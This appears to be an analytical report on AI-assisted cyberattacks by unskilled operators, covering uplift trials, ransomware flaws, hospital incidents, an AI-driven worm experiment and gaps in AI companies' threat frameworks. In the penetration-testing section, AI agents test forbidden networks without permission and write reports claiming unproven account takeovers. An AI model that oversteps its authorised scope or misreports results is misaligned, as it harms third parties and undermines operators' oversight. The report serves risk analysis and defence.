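*3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu's November 2026 investigation for the security company Bitdefender, describes an attack on a group of British schools that September by an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group. The attackers were not beginners. A person seems to have chosen each task while an AI model wrote the commands and retried the ones that failed. Nine retries each came 40 to 101 seconds after the previous attempt, whether the model made a tiny change or rewrote the command completely. A person would probably have needed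 longer for the rewrites.

The clearest error was a request to the schools' backup software that did not match the maker's manual. Baciu thinks this is typical of a model writing from memory. Bitdefender could not examine the attacker's machine, so it doesn't know which model was involved or whether a person was copying commands back and forth.

Coker (2026) reports in *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compro* that the attackers copied 40 financial files and encrypted 37 of the 50 machines they reached. Bitdefender's researchers said the attackers already had all the skills the operation needed. Coker mentions no unintended damage. AI seems to have saved the attackers labour on work they could have checked themselves.

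### What 832 banned accounts can show

Single cases can't show how common AI-dependent attackers are. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on who the user seemed to be, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

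Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the increase, but they also found that the kinds of requests changed. Requests to develop attack tools became less common, and requests that make sense only after a break-in, such as listing the accounts on a network, became more common. More people of low or middling skill were using Claude during live operations as well as to prepare for them.

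They then tested whether technical skill predicted risk. Skill was part of the score, so they took it out and compared it with the rest. The correlation was 0.28, which, when squared, means that skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. An investigator who knew how skilled an account's user was could therefore infer little about the rest of the score.

We would expect a weak link between skill and risk if AI now supplies the skill that dangerous work used to require, but the way the accounts were chosen could also produce one. Guru and colleagues included only banned accounts whose activities they knew in enough detail to classify. Highly skilled attackers may avoid detection or use other models, and beginners who attempt nothing serious may never come to an investigator's attention. A sample with too few of both groups would show a weaker link than exists among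 attackers in general. There is also no similar figure from before AI for comparison.

The score measures how worrying an account is, whatever its user intended, and doesn't record whether a tool did something the user had not foreseen. The study is therefore decent evidence that unskilled people now attempt dangerous things, but it doesn't show how often those attempts go wrong in unexpected ways.

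One heading in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reads "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its best example is a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for political reasons) who targeted 42 organisations alone and got into at least 14 of them. Anthropic also observes that criminals often give an AI agent a general goal and leave the details to it, without directly understanding the network they have entered.

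Other cases in the report fit the heading less well. One operation resembled Russian state espionage. Another group included two computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. AI made these people faster, but they were already fairly sophisticated.

None of the hacking cases Anthropic describes there involves an operator causing unplanned damage. The closest is a criminal who carelessly exposed access details for their own servers and messaging accounts, which mostly endangered the criminal. The hacktivist deliberately caused one of the nastier effects by tampering with a victim's backups, presumably so that restoring them would let the hacktivist back in.

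This absence is only weak evidence that such damage is rare. Anthropic picked its most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical, so a beginner's botched attack was less likely to be included. The company sees what people ask its models to do, but it may never learn whether a victim could open their files again.

### Trials with beginners

Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI help than with the other means available. Researchers can measure it in trials that give AI to some participants and not to others. Records of real attacks can't show what the same people would have managed without AI.

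*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute and run at the research organisation RAND between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants could use leading AI models from 2025, and the other half could not. The tasks included three complete, multi-step attacks on practice systems.

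AI helped less than the stories about attackers suggest. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Most of the differences in completion rates were small enough to be due to chance, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. The novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggested to the researchers that AI had given them basic skills or the motivation to keep going.

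Some of the same researchers soon had to revise that conclusion. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, a program that lets Claude models work as agents, on the same challenges, using two newer models. It solved every challenge in under an hour, while people in the earlier trial had had eight hours, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers gave it plain instructions that contained no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

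The researchers ran this test themselves and did not test novices. Their conclusion about novices is still reasonable, because a novice could have typed everything the researchers typed.

The switch from chatbots to agents probably affects users' understanding as much as their performance. Someone who uses a chatbot to attack a system has to carry out each suggestion and see what happens, and may learn something from the failures. An agent's operator can skip these steps and look only at the result. On the hardest of these challenges, people went from almost certain failure to having a tool that finishes within the hour, without needing to know more.

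In the retest, one model unexpectedly used progress that a different model had already made on the same system, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues warn that agents could build on other attackers' earlier break-ins in the same way. A novice whose agent did this might not realise that someone else had already broken in.

Results were more mixed in a 72-hour competition run by Hack The Box, a platform for practising security skills, in which 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one challenge. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the AI teams completed significantly more challenges and that their advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) emphasises instead that less-skilled teams got weaker results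 from AI than experienced ones, partly because they worked more slowly and got stuck in loops.

Both accounts can be true if AI helped weak teams solve more challenges but also led them to waste time on dead ends they did not recognise. But the organisers did not randomly assign which teams used AI, so the teams that used it may have differed in other ways.

In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner (2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an AI agent on practice challenges. The student and the agent tried many strategies and spent little time on each, which is an efficient way to find something that works but perhaps not to learn why it does. Schachner presents the work as a case study, and one student can't show how beginners behave in general.

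### More success and more straying

The best measurement of people's AI agents doing things they weren't supposed to comes from professional-style security testing. In a penetration test, a client pays someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. The client also sets a scope, a list of the systems the tester may touch. Systems outside the scope may belong to another company or be too delicate to test.

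In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people, paired them mainly by testing experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent. Everyone had eight hours to test identical copies of a practice network. Experts checked each reported weakness against recordings of the session. The accepted and rejected totals in the table below are calculated from the published averages and counts.

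| | 20 testers with AI | 20 testers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Testers who found weaknesses on internal systems | 13 | 3 |
| Reported weaknesses that experts accepted | 306 | 112 |
| Reported weaknesses that experts rejected | 105 | 27 |
| Testers who went outside the scope | 15 | 2 |
| Actions outside the scope | 505 | 8 |

AI made the testers much more productive, although the highest scorer worked without it. It also led most of them to act outside the limits they had agreed to. Four testers account for 87% of the 505 actions outside those limits, so the total is a poor guide to what a typical tester did. But when Yu and colleagues excluded those four and their partners, 11 of the remaining 16 testers with AI had still gone outside the limits, compared with 2 of 16 without it.

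In one recorded session, a tester asked the agent to check the connection to two permitted parts of the network. The agent discovered another part, which was off limits, and tested it without asking. In another session, the agent offered a forbidden network as one of several options, and the tester picked it. The agent later identified the network as outside the original scope but carried on, treating the tester's choice as permission. In a third session, the agent refused at one point to test forbidden networks, but actions outside the scope still took place later.

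The testers were not novices, and nobody was harmed because the practice network was isolated. The results still matter for novices, who lack the advantages these testers had. The testers knew what a scope was, had one in writing, and intervened 1,131 times in total. More than a fifth of those interventions were attempts to restrict or stop what the agent was doing.

Supervision may have helped somewhat. When Yu and colleagues let the same agent work alone, it went outside the scope 73 times, more than in 16 of the 20 supervised sessions but fewer than in the other four. That comparison depends on a single unsupervised run, though.

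### Do people know when they are wrong?

People who lack understanding can still be safe if they realise it and hold back. To find out whether they do, researchers have to measure confidence as well as performance. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in another field that recorded both at regular intervals, for participants with and without AI. The researchers also asked participants how long they would have taken in the other group.

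The same design would suit a security trial. If AI raised novices' confidence more than their scores, it would be making them less aware of their own mistakes, whereas similar increases in both would suggest that it was making them more capable without making them more reckless.

Yu and colleagues' trial offers an indirect clue, because testers in effect vouch for the findings they submit. Experts rejected about 26% of findings from testers with AI and 19% from testers without it. Each group had only 20 people, who were very different from one another, so the gap could easily be due to chance. But the AI group submitted so many more findings that it had nearly four times as many rejected. Not all of these were false, since the experts also rejected findings that only repeated or extended another one.

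Some of the AI-written reports were clearly wrong. One described an account takeover that nobody had shown to work, and another attributed a real weakness to the wrong machine. The testers who avoided such errors tended to do so by asking the agent for changes. One told the agent to state that the same takeover had not been completed, and the submitted report included that statement. Another tried to reproduce a result, failed, and got the agent to correct it.

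People need some knowledge of what could be wrong with a claim to notice that it needs checking. In Yu and colleagues' separate survey of people with testing experience, about three-quarters of those who used AI said they substantially verified its output before relying on it. A novice might be just as willing to check, but would find it harder to know what to check.

Knowledge also mattered when an agent's assessment was too pessimistic. Two testers' agents reported that no promising routes were left. One tester accepted this and stopped. The other told the agent to keep looking, and it got into the internal network. An operator who can't judge an agent's claims may therefore give up too soon as well as go too far.

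### Would better models make understanding unnecessary?

Most drivers could not check the software in their car's brakes, but this rarely matters because the manufacturer has tested it. The same might become true of AI-built tools. If models make fewer mistakes and test their own work, novices will do less accidental harm, even if they understand no more than they do now.

The retest at RAND supports this prediction, since newer models reliably did what people using older ones could not. The general trend supports it too. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* covers an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute of the length of the longest security tasks that leading models can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. In February 2026, the institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months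 since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold in a year.

How much novices benefit from this improvement depends on whether they take on harder tasks. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute's worth of a task, and a task at today's limit fails 20% of the time. A year later, the same task would fail only about 4% of the time, but a task six times as long would still fail about 20% of the time. Operators who kept attempting the same tasks would see far fewer failures, while those who always attempted the hardest thing their agent could do would see about as many as before, in larger projects. The shift towards live operations among Anthropic's banned accounts suggests that at least some attackers become more ambitious.

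Models can already catch some mistakes, both their own and people's. When a tester in Yu and colleagues' trial asked the agent to review its own report, the agent found inconsistencies, repeated the test and corrected the details. Another agent pointed out that its tester had misread how the network was connected.

However, an agent that checks its own work catches only the kinds of mistakes it chooses to check for. JADEPUFFER's agent failed to save the encryption key, even though, according to Trend Micro, it rewrote its own code when data arrived in an unexpected format. A more capable model might well have caught the mistake by trying to restore a sample file, which takes no knowledge of the victim or the operator's wishes. Mistakes of this kind seem the most likely to disappear as models improve.

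Staying within limits is a different problem because the code often doesn't show what the limits are. Whether an agent may access a machine depends on who owns it and what the owner has agreed to. Yu and colleagues' survey gives some idea of what happens as people hand over more of the work. Each of the 159 AI users could name up to two problems that they met most often.

| What the tester mainly leaves to AI | Unreliable attack code | Wrong technical judgments | Straying outside limits |
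|---|---|---|---|
| Help with small steps (18 people) | 39% | 17% | 6% |
| Whole subtasks (27) | 37% | 19% | 26% |
| A share in the decisions (54) | 39% | 28% | 17% |
| The whole goal, under supervision (60) | 18% | 33% | 43% |

People who handed an agent the whole goal complained about unreliable code half as often as the others, and they complained most about agents going where they shouldn't. They also reported more wrong judgments, which suggests that technical faults don't just disappear when people delegate more. The survey compares different people's accounts of their own experience, and nearly all of them appear to be in mainland China, so it can't show that delegating caused the difference. It suggests that even when the code works, operators still have to worry about where the agent will use it.

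More obedient models would help if the operator sets the right limits. An experienced tester knows to exclude a hospital's live systems, but a novice may not know that they are connected. Yu and colleagues recommend enforcing the scope with technical controls, such as blocking the agent from every network not on an approved list. Like Replit's separation of its databases, this doesn't rely on the agent's obedience, but someone still has to draw up the list, and a criminal has little reason to do so.

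The trial's agent ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and a different model might have stayed within the scope better, a limitation that favours the optimists. Yu and colleagues chose this model partly because it would do authorised testing without frequent safety-related interruptions. Attackers may choose their models for much the same reason. In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those had to try again at least three times. If the most careful models are also the ones that refuse, people with harmful aims will tend to use other models, and improvements in the best models may reach them late.

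## Do an attacker's mistakes limit the harm or enlarge it?

A coding error in ransomware can enlarge the harm by destroying the only decryption key, as in Sicarii, or limit it by leaving a copy of the key where the victim can find it. An operator who can't read the code can't control which of these happens. If better AI models make fewer mistakes, some victims of crime will be worse off, because they won't have an attacker's error to help them recover.

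### VolkLocker left its key behind

CyberVolk, a pro-Russian hacktivist group, began renting out ransomware called VolkLocker in August 2025. SentinelOne's *CyberVolk Returns* describes a flaw in the program, which saves an unprotected copy of its key on the victim's machine and never deletes it. Since one key encrypts every file on that machine, a victim who found the copy could restore them all without paying.

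SentinelOne thinks the copy is probably left over from testing, and that CyberVolk may not know its affiliates are using versions that still make one. The group was recruiting less skilled affiliates at the time, with prices starting at $800, and they are unlikely to notice the fault. SentinelOne doesn't mention AI, so the case is evidence about unskilled operators, not AI-written code.

Victims have little time to use the key left on their machine. By default, the program deletes the user's documents, pictures, downloads and desktop files after 48 hours. It also deletes them if someone enters too many wrong keys, and the default limit is three. A victim who tried keys without expert help could therefore lose the files while the right key was still on the machine. SentinelOne doesn't report that anyone has recovered files with that key.

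### Mistakes that give the attacker away

Other mistakes limit the harm by alerting defenders. The bug in the LiteLLM malware exposed the theft so quickly that FutureSearch published a warning by 12:30 UTC, less than two hours after the poisoned version went online.

Careless operators also expose their own servers, which is how researchers obtained the firewall attacker's notes and a copy of JADEPUFFER's ENCFORGE program. Much of what we know about how skilled these people are comes from such lapses, but they can also expose victims' stolen passwords to other criminals.

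The harm also depends on when the victim discovers the problem. A company that discovers a theft early can change its passwords before anyone uses them, but a lost encryption key is usually discovered only after the files can't be recovered. By then, the discovery can help only other victims.

### Should researchers publish a flaw that helps victims?

Criminals read security research, so anyone who announces a way to recover files also tells the criminals what to fix. ProPublica's *The Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Hackers Had a Secret Weapon* (2021) describes a well-known example. In December 2020, Fabian Wosar and Michael Gillespie, members of a volunteer group that breaks ransomware, found that the DarkSide gang was reusing keys, so a key one victim had paid for could restore another's files. They did not announce the discovery publicly and looked for victims through companies that respond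 to attacks.

On January 11, 2021, the antivirus company Bitdefender, which says it did not know of their work, announced a free recovery tool based on the same flaw. The next day DarkSide thanked Bitdefender for the help and said it had fixed the problem.

That May, DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which shut down a pipeline carrying 45% of the fuel used on the U.S. East Coast and paid $4.4 million for a key. ProPublica suggests that without Bitdefender's announcement, Colonial might have quietly restored its systems with Wosar and Gillespie's tool. For that to happen, DarkSide would have had to overlook the flaw for about four more months, and Colonial would have had to be one of the victims with a shared key. DarkSide said the problem affected up to 40% of keys.

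Four months is plausible, because helpers kept a flaw in the Rhysida ransomware secret for nine. Wosar found the flaw in May 2023, the month of the gang's first known attacks, and has said that "hundreds of systems" were decrypted afterwards. *Rhysida ransomware secretly decrypted nine months ago* (Cimpanu, 2024) recounts how the secret ended in February 2024, when South Korean researchers, at least the fourth party to find the flaw, published the decryption method and a free tool. Rhysida hit more than 80 victims during those nine months. Cimpanu reports that security researchers now strongly disapprove of publishing this kind of tool, but doubts that such flaws make the biggest difference even when they stay secret.

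Bogdan Botezatu of Bitdefender defended the tool's release, telling ProPublica that most victims don't know any ransomware specialists and will never hear of a tool that isn't public, whereas criminals can find out about it by posing as victims. Bitdefender had helped more than a dozen DarkSide victims directly and believed that many others had used the tool on their own. Wosar replied that gangs now employ people who can take a recovery tool apart and fix the flaw it exploits within a day. He also found that Bitdefender's tool damaged some of the files it unlocked, although Bitdefender said it had tested the tool exhaustively.

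An older case shows how hard it is to settle this from outcomes. In 2014, Wosar quietly helped to restore at least 350 computers that the CryptoDefense ransomware had locked. Symantec then described the ransomware's flaw in a blog post, and within 24 hours the criminals were spreading a corrected version, which later made $325 million under the name CryptoWall. It is hard to blame Symantec for all of that money, because the criminals had already realised that somebody was unlocking their victims' files and might have found the flaw themselves.

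Whether to publish a flaw in a gang's ransomware depends largely on how many victims are still to come. Publishing it helps everyone whose files are already locked, including people with no contacts in the field, while keeping it secret helps later victims if they find the right expert. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest when a gang is new and growing, and weakest when it has shut down.

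By that reasoning, SentinelOne published the VolkLocker flaw early, only months after the service appeared. CyberVolk could fix the flaw by deleting a small piece of code. But affiliates who already had the flawed version might keep using it, especially if they don't follow security research, and their victims could still benefit from the flaw.

### Flaws that destroy data are different

Even the attackers can't reverse the damage from flaws like the ones in Sicarii and VECT, so researchers who expose these flaws don't take away a victim's chance of recovery. When Coveware described the fault in Nitrogen, it warned victims that paying would not help, which could save them a large ransom.

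If the criminals read the warning and repair their program, later victims also benefit, because their files would at least be recoverable. But a repaired version can earn money and attract more attackers, whereas ransomware that never restores files should eventually deter victims from paying and affiliates from using it. After a repair, each attack would do less permanent damage, but there might be more attacks. No published study measures which effect is larger.

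Researchers can reduce the problem by publishing only what victims need to know, such as which files can't be recovered, and withholding the exact cause, which is more useful to the developers. But other analysts can't check the claim without that evidence, and a company about to give up on its files has good reason to want a second opinion. The cause also may not stay secret for long. Developers who read that large files are lost will know roughly where to look, and an AI model could help them find and fix the error.

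### The wrong victim in Düsseldorf

Some mistakes are about the target rather than the tool. In September 2020, ransomware damaged 30 servers at Düsseldorf's University Hospital. According to *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)* in the International cyber law: interactive toolkit, the attackers had addressed their ransom note to Heinrich Heine University, with which the hospital is affiliated. When the police told them they had hit a hospital, they handed over the decryption key without payment and disappeared. This suggests they hit the hospital by mistake, though criminals afraid of the attention might have done the same.

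The key worked, but restoring the systems took nearly two weeks. During that time the hospital could treat at most half its usual number of patients, and it cancelled hundreds of operations and other procedures.

On September 11, an ambulance took a 78-year-old woman with an aortic aneurysm to Wuppertal, 32 kilometres away, because the Düsseldorf hospital could not admit her. She died soon afterwards. Prosecutors investigated the attackers for negligent homicide, and news outlets around the world reported her death as the first from a cyberattack. Two months later, Cologne's chief public prosecutor, Markus Hartmann, concluded that her illness was the sole cause of her death. "The delay was of no relevance to the final outcome," he told Wired UK (quoted in Pressman, 2020, *Fact check*). Prosecutors then closed the homicide inquiry, TechTarget confirmed.

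The correction reached fewer people than the original story, and Microsoft still cited the death in a blog post that November. The Düsseldorf attack is good evidence that a mistaken attack can disrupt a hospital for weeks, but it shouldn't be counted as a fatal accident.

In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs laboratories for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust said that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors, as reported in the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*. Nothing suggests that these attackers had chosen the wrong target, but the case shows that the kind of delay feared in Düsseldorf can contribute to a death.

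The attackers in Düsseldorf could partly undo the damage because they had a decryption key to hand over. An affiliate who hit a hospital by mistake with Sicarii could not provide a key, even if they wanted to. A novice risks both attacking the wrong network and using a tool whose damage can't be reversed, because the same lack of knowledge makes it hard to recognize either mistake.

### Hospitals and small organisations have the most to lose

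A two-week computer outage would lose a shop money, but a hospital's patients may not be able to wait that long for care. Hospitals also share suppliers, so an attack on one company can reach many of them. The Synnovis attack delayed more than 11,000 appointments, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025). Cimpanu reported that in February 2024 ransomware hit a platform that Romanian hospitals use to manage patients' data, directly affecting 21 hospitals and forcing another 79 to disconnect from the internet. The attackers asked for €175,000, a small sum for disrupting 100 hospitals. An operator who saw only one server might not have known how many hospitals depended on it.

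Small organisations are less likely than large ones to have a specialist on staff or a tested backup, so permanent loss hurts them more. They are also less likely to know the people who quietly recover files, which was Botezatu's point about secret tools. Mistakes that leave files recoverable may therefore help mostly well-connected victims, while mistakes that destroy files may do the most harm to badly prepared ones. The known victims of VECT and Sicarii are too few to test this.

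### How large could an accident be?

No novice is known to have caused a very large accident with an AI-built tool. Three events that other people caused give some idea of what is possible.

WannaCry, a ransomware worm, reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries in May 2017. NotPetya spread around the world later that year and caused over $10 billion in damage, according to the journalist Andy Greenberg, cited in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate.

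| Event | What spread | Estimated scale |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | A ransomware worm | Over 200,000 computers |
| NotPetya, 2017 | A destructive worm | Over $10 billion in damage |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A faulty update to security software | About 8.5 million computers |

CrowdStrike's update was the only one of these that was purely an accident, and it affected about 40 times as many computers as WannaCry. The difference in harm was smaller than that, because a crashed computer usually still has its files. The update could reach so many computers because CrowdStrike, a professional company, already had access to millions of them. A novice would have to get that kind of access first, for example by stealing the publishing keys of a popular software package.

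The best documented case is WannaCry's effect on England's National Health Service. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found in its *Investigation* (2017) that the worm disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It had locked devices at only 34. The other 46 reported disruption but were not listed as infected, and in some cases the disruption came from shutting down email and other systems as a precaution before central advice arrived. The worm also locked devices at 595 family doctors' practices.

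NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the true number at over 19,000. Five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. Nobody recorded how many ambulances were diverted, and the health department did not know what the disruption had cost.

The worm that caused all this was not aimed at the NHS and spent less than a day locking devices. On the first evening, a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in its code that stopped it from locking more machines. This feature of the attackers' own program limited the harm, although the disruption to NHS services lasted about a week. The infected NHS organisations could also have limited the harm, since all of them were running unpatched or outdated Windows software. The National Audit Office notes that the NHS's technology agency had sent out warnings in March and April.

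### An AI-driven worm in a closed network

In June 2026, Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto and elsewhere published an experiment with a worm that uses an AI model to choose its attack on each machine. They ran it 15 times, for a week each time, in an isolated virtual network of 33 deliberately vulnerable machines. With nobody directing it, the worm gained a high level of control over an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to an average of 20.4 of them.

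Those averages are 70% and 62% of the network. Guan and colleagues give the first as 73.8%, but they appear to have divided 23.1 by the 31.3 weaknesses that the worm correctly identified instead of by the 33 machines.

A real company's network would probably be harder to cross. The test network had no internal barriers, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case, and the worm still took about five days to reach half of it, which is slower than traditional worms. The worm also didn't try to hide, and it used only weaknesses that were already public. In *A new AI-powered computer worm* (Goldman, 2026), the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly points out that companies have monitoring and access controls that could change the result dramatically. A worm of this kind also has to move large AI model files, which defenders could notice, although O'Reilly expects the defenders' advantage to shrink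 as models get smaller.

Experts built the worm, so the experiment can't show what a novice could do. Building one still takes technical expertise, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*, and the researchers have not released their code. But a novice can run a tool that someone else built. Beginners used Hidden Tear after its author published it, and anyone could download Shai-Hulud's code after May 2026.

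### Will novices' accidents stay small?

There is a good case that an attacker's mistakes limit the harm. The tools are often crude, which makes them easier to notice, as happened with the LiteLLM malware. Sicarii has one claimed victim and VECT perhaps four. Ordinary ransomware also needs somebody to break into each network, so the damage from a single bad program is limited by how many networks its affiliates break into. Patching can stop a worm that relies on one weakness. Defenders may also be getting better at catching worms in software packages, since the outbreaks of September and October 2026 were far smaller than ChainDrop in August.

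A few rare disasters could still do more damage than all the small accidents put together. That depends on how quickly accidents become rarer as they become more damaging. The largest accidents do most of the total damage if those that are ten times as damaging are less than ten times as rare, and the small ones do most of it if they are more than ten times as rare.

Suppose novices' ordinary accidents cost $50 million a year in total, and each year there is also a 1% chance of an accident as costly as NotPetya. The rare accident would add an average of $100 million a year, twice the cost of all the ordinary ones combined. Yet the chance of going four years without one would be about 96%. Even if the annual risk were 10%, that chance would be about 66%.

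These figures are invented, but they illustrate a real problem. AI models that can write useful code have been available to the public for only about four years, so the lack of a disaster so far is weak evidence of whether the yearly risk is one in ten, one in a hundred or practically zero. Past worms don't tell us the risk from unskilled people either, because Morris was an expert and a state created NotPetya.

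The argument that accidents stay small is strongest for ransomware that people have to carry from one network to the next. It is much weaker for code that copies itself or reaches victims through a shared supplier or popular package, because the size of the accident then depends mainly on how many machines are connected and very little on the operator's skill. Patching may also protect less well than it did in 2017 if worms can choose among many weaknesses, as the Toronto worm did. A large accident would still require a novice to get hold of such code and release it, and the code to spread before anyone stopped it, and no public case has met all of those conditions.

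A single accident could matter most in biology, but AI companies' published risk thresholds concentrate on weapons. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework covers models that could help novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy covers models that could help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. Neither sets a separate threshold for accidents, whether caused by a well-meaning amateur or by a would-be attacker who loses control of the material. Conventional biosafety rules cover accidental release, but they are written mainly for laboratories with trained staff and somebody in charge. Refusing dangerous help to everyone would reduce the risk of both attacks and accidents. Safeguards based on detecting signs of malicious intent would do less to prevent accidents, because a well-meaning amateur wouldn't show any.

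## How should threat models count harm that nobody intended?

A threat model sets out who could cause harm, how they could do it, how likely it is and how bad it would be. AI companies use threat models to decide which abilities of a new AI model to test and what protections it needs before release. Their published frameworks mostly describe two sources of danger: a person who wants to do harm and an AI model that misbehaves. A Sicarii affiliate whose victims permanently lose their files only partly fits the first description, and a founder who unknowingly publishes an open database fits neither.

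### Where novices appear in the frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the threshold for biological and chemical threats if it gives meaningful help to a "novice", meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", who wants to create a known threat. This novice knows some science, and so is more capable than someone who runs vibe-coded ransomware without being able to read it.

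The cybersecurity thresholds don't include the operator's skill. A model can reach the higher one, Critical, if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal". Anyone can supply a goal, so a novice could run such a model without understanding it. But the dangers OpenAI lists are mostly things an attacker would want, such as hacking military or industrial systems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical threshold.

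OpenAI plans separate safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models, which it calls "two of the main ways" that severe harm could happen. The word "main" allows for other ways. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still described protection after release as covering "misuse and misalignment". The International AI Safety Report 2026 similarly separates malicious use from malfunctions.

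Neither category covers Moltbook well. Its founder meant no harm, and the AI model apparently built what the founder asked for.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) comes closer to including accidents. Published in May, it explains how the company meets new legal requirements, including California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework lists the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear "attacks or accidents". But its entry on cyber offense mentions only attacks, and the people it says AI might help are "malicious actors".

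Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, has no threshold for cyberattacks. It mentions people with "basic technical backgrounds" only in connection with chemical and biological weapons. It uses the word "inadvertently" about somebody directing an AI system toward sabotage, not about unskilled users causing damage by accident.

| Framework | Wording on low-skilled people | Wording on unintended effects |
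|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "novice" actors, for biological and chemical threats | Safeguards for "a malicious user" and "a misaligned model" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | "lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" | "attacks or accidents", but not for cyber offense |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | "basic technical backgrounds", for chemical and biological weapons | AI sabotage directed "deliberately or inadvertently" |

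Some of Anthropic's wording is broad enough to cover accidents. At the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, the company recommends that developers show that users "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". This wording applies whether or not the users intend the harm. Similar wording about cyberattacks would cover a novice who lost control of a worm.

### Most accidents are too small for these frameworks

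The frameworks also leave out most unplanned harm because it is too small. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. NotPetya, which caused over $10 billion in damage, would fall far short. Anthropic's policy addresses catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also concerns "severe risks", and Google DeepMind (2025) has narrowed the definitions of its critical capability levels to the threats that need the strictest controls.

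OpenAI's governance framework sets a lower threshold, which includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. NotPetya would meet that threshold, but ten thousand separate accidents costing $200,000 each would not, even though they would cost $2 billion in total.

Companies can reasonably defend this focus, but only for small accidents. OpenAI says its wider safety work deals with less severe harms, and Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. A framework that tracked every lost database might also distract from the dangers it was written for. But damage from a worm that spread far beyond its operator's plan could pass the $1 billion mark, and it would be just as severe whatever the operator intended.

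Capability thresholds create a different problem, because they generally rise with what a model can do. OpenAI's governance framework has three tiers of cyber risk. The lowest includes help with known methods of attack, and the highest covers a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws without human help. Ransomware that loses its keys causes permanent data loss but needs no new method, so a model that wrote it would belong in the lowest tier on that evidence. Tiers like these help judge how powerful an attack could become, but they don't measure how often a weaker model's mistakes will ruin somebody's data.

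### A score that adds instead of multiplying

Anthropic's AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) takes some account of accidents. Guru and colleagues used it to rate the 832 banned accounts described earlier. Its three parts are the threat the user poses, how much the model contributed to what the user asked for, and the actual or potential impact.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any of them is zero. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack that lacks an essential element fails. Guru and colleagues add the parts instead, because they wanted to know which users and techniques most deserve defenders' attention.

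A threat model that multiplies scores for factors such as intent can miss danger. An inexperienced user experimenting with an AI coding agent might inadvertently make working attack software, such as a "wormable" exploit, which could spread by itself. The user has practically no hostile intent, so multiplication would give a score of zero, even though the AI has helped to make something dangerous. The same problem arises when a user with clear malicious intent has built working malware but has no known victims.

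The scores below are invented to show the difference. Each part is out of 10, and all three parts have equal weight.

| User | Threat profile | Model's contribution | Impact | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner who accidentally makes a wormable exploit | 0 | 9 | 8 | 17 | 0 |
| Criminal with working malware and no known victim | 8 | 7 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Criminal who carries out a minor attack with some AI help | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 |

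Addition puts the beginner at the top of the list, while multiplication puts the beginner level with someone who has done nothing. But with addition, the total no longer predicts anything. Guru and colleagues say their scores measure how concerning a case is and don't predict whether an attack will succeed. An analyst also can't add up the scores of many accounts to estimate the damage those accounts will cause.

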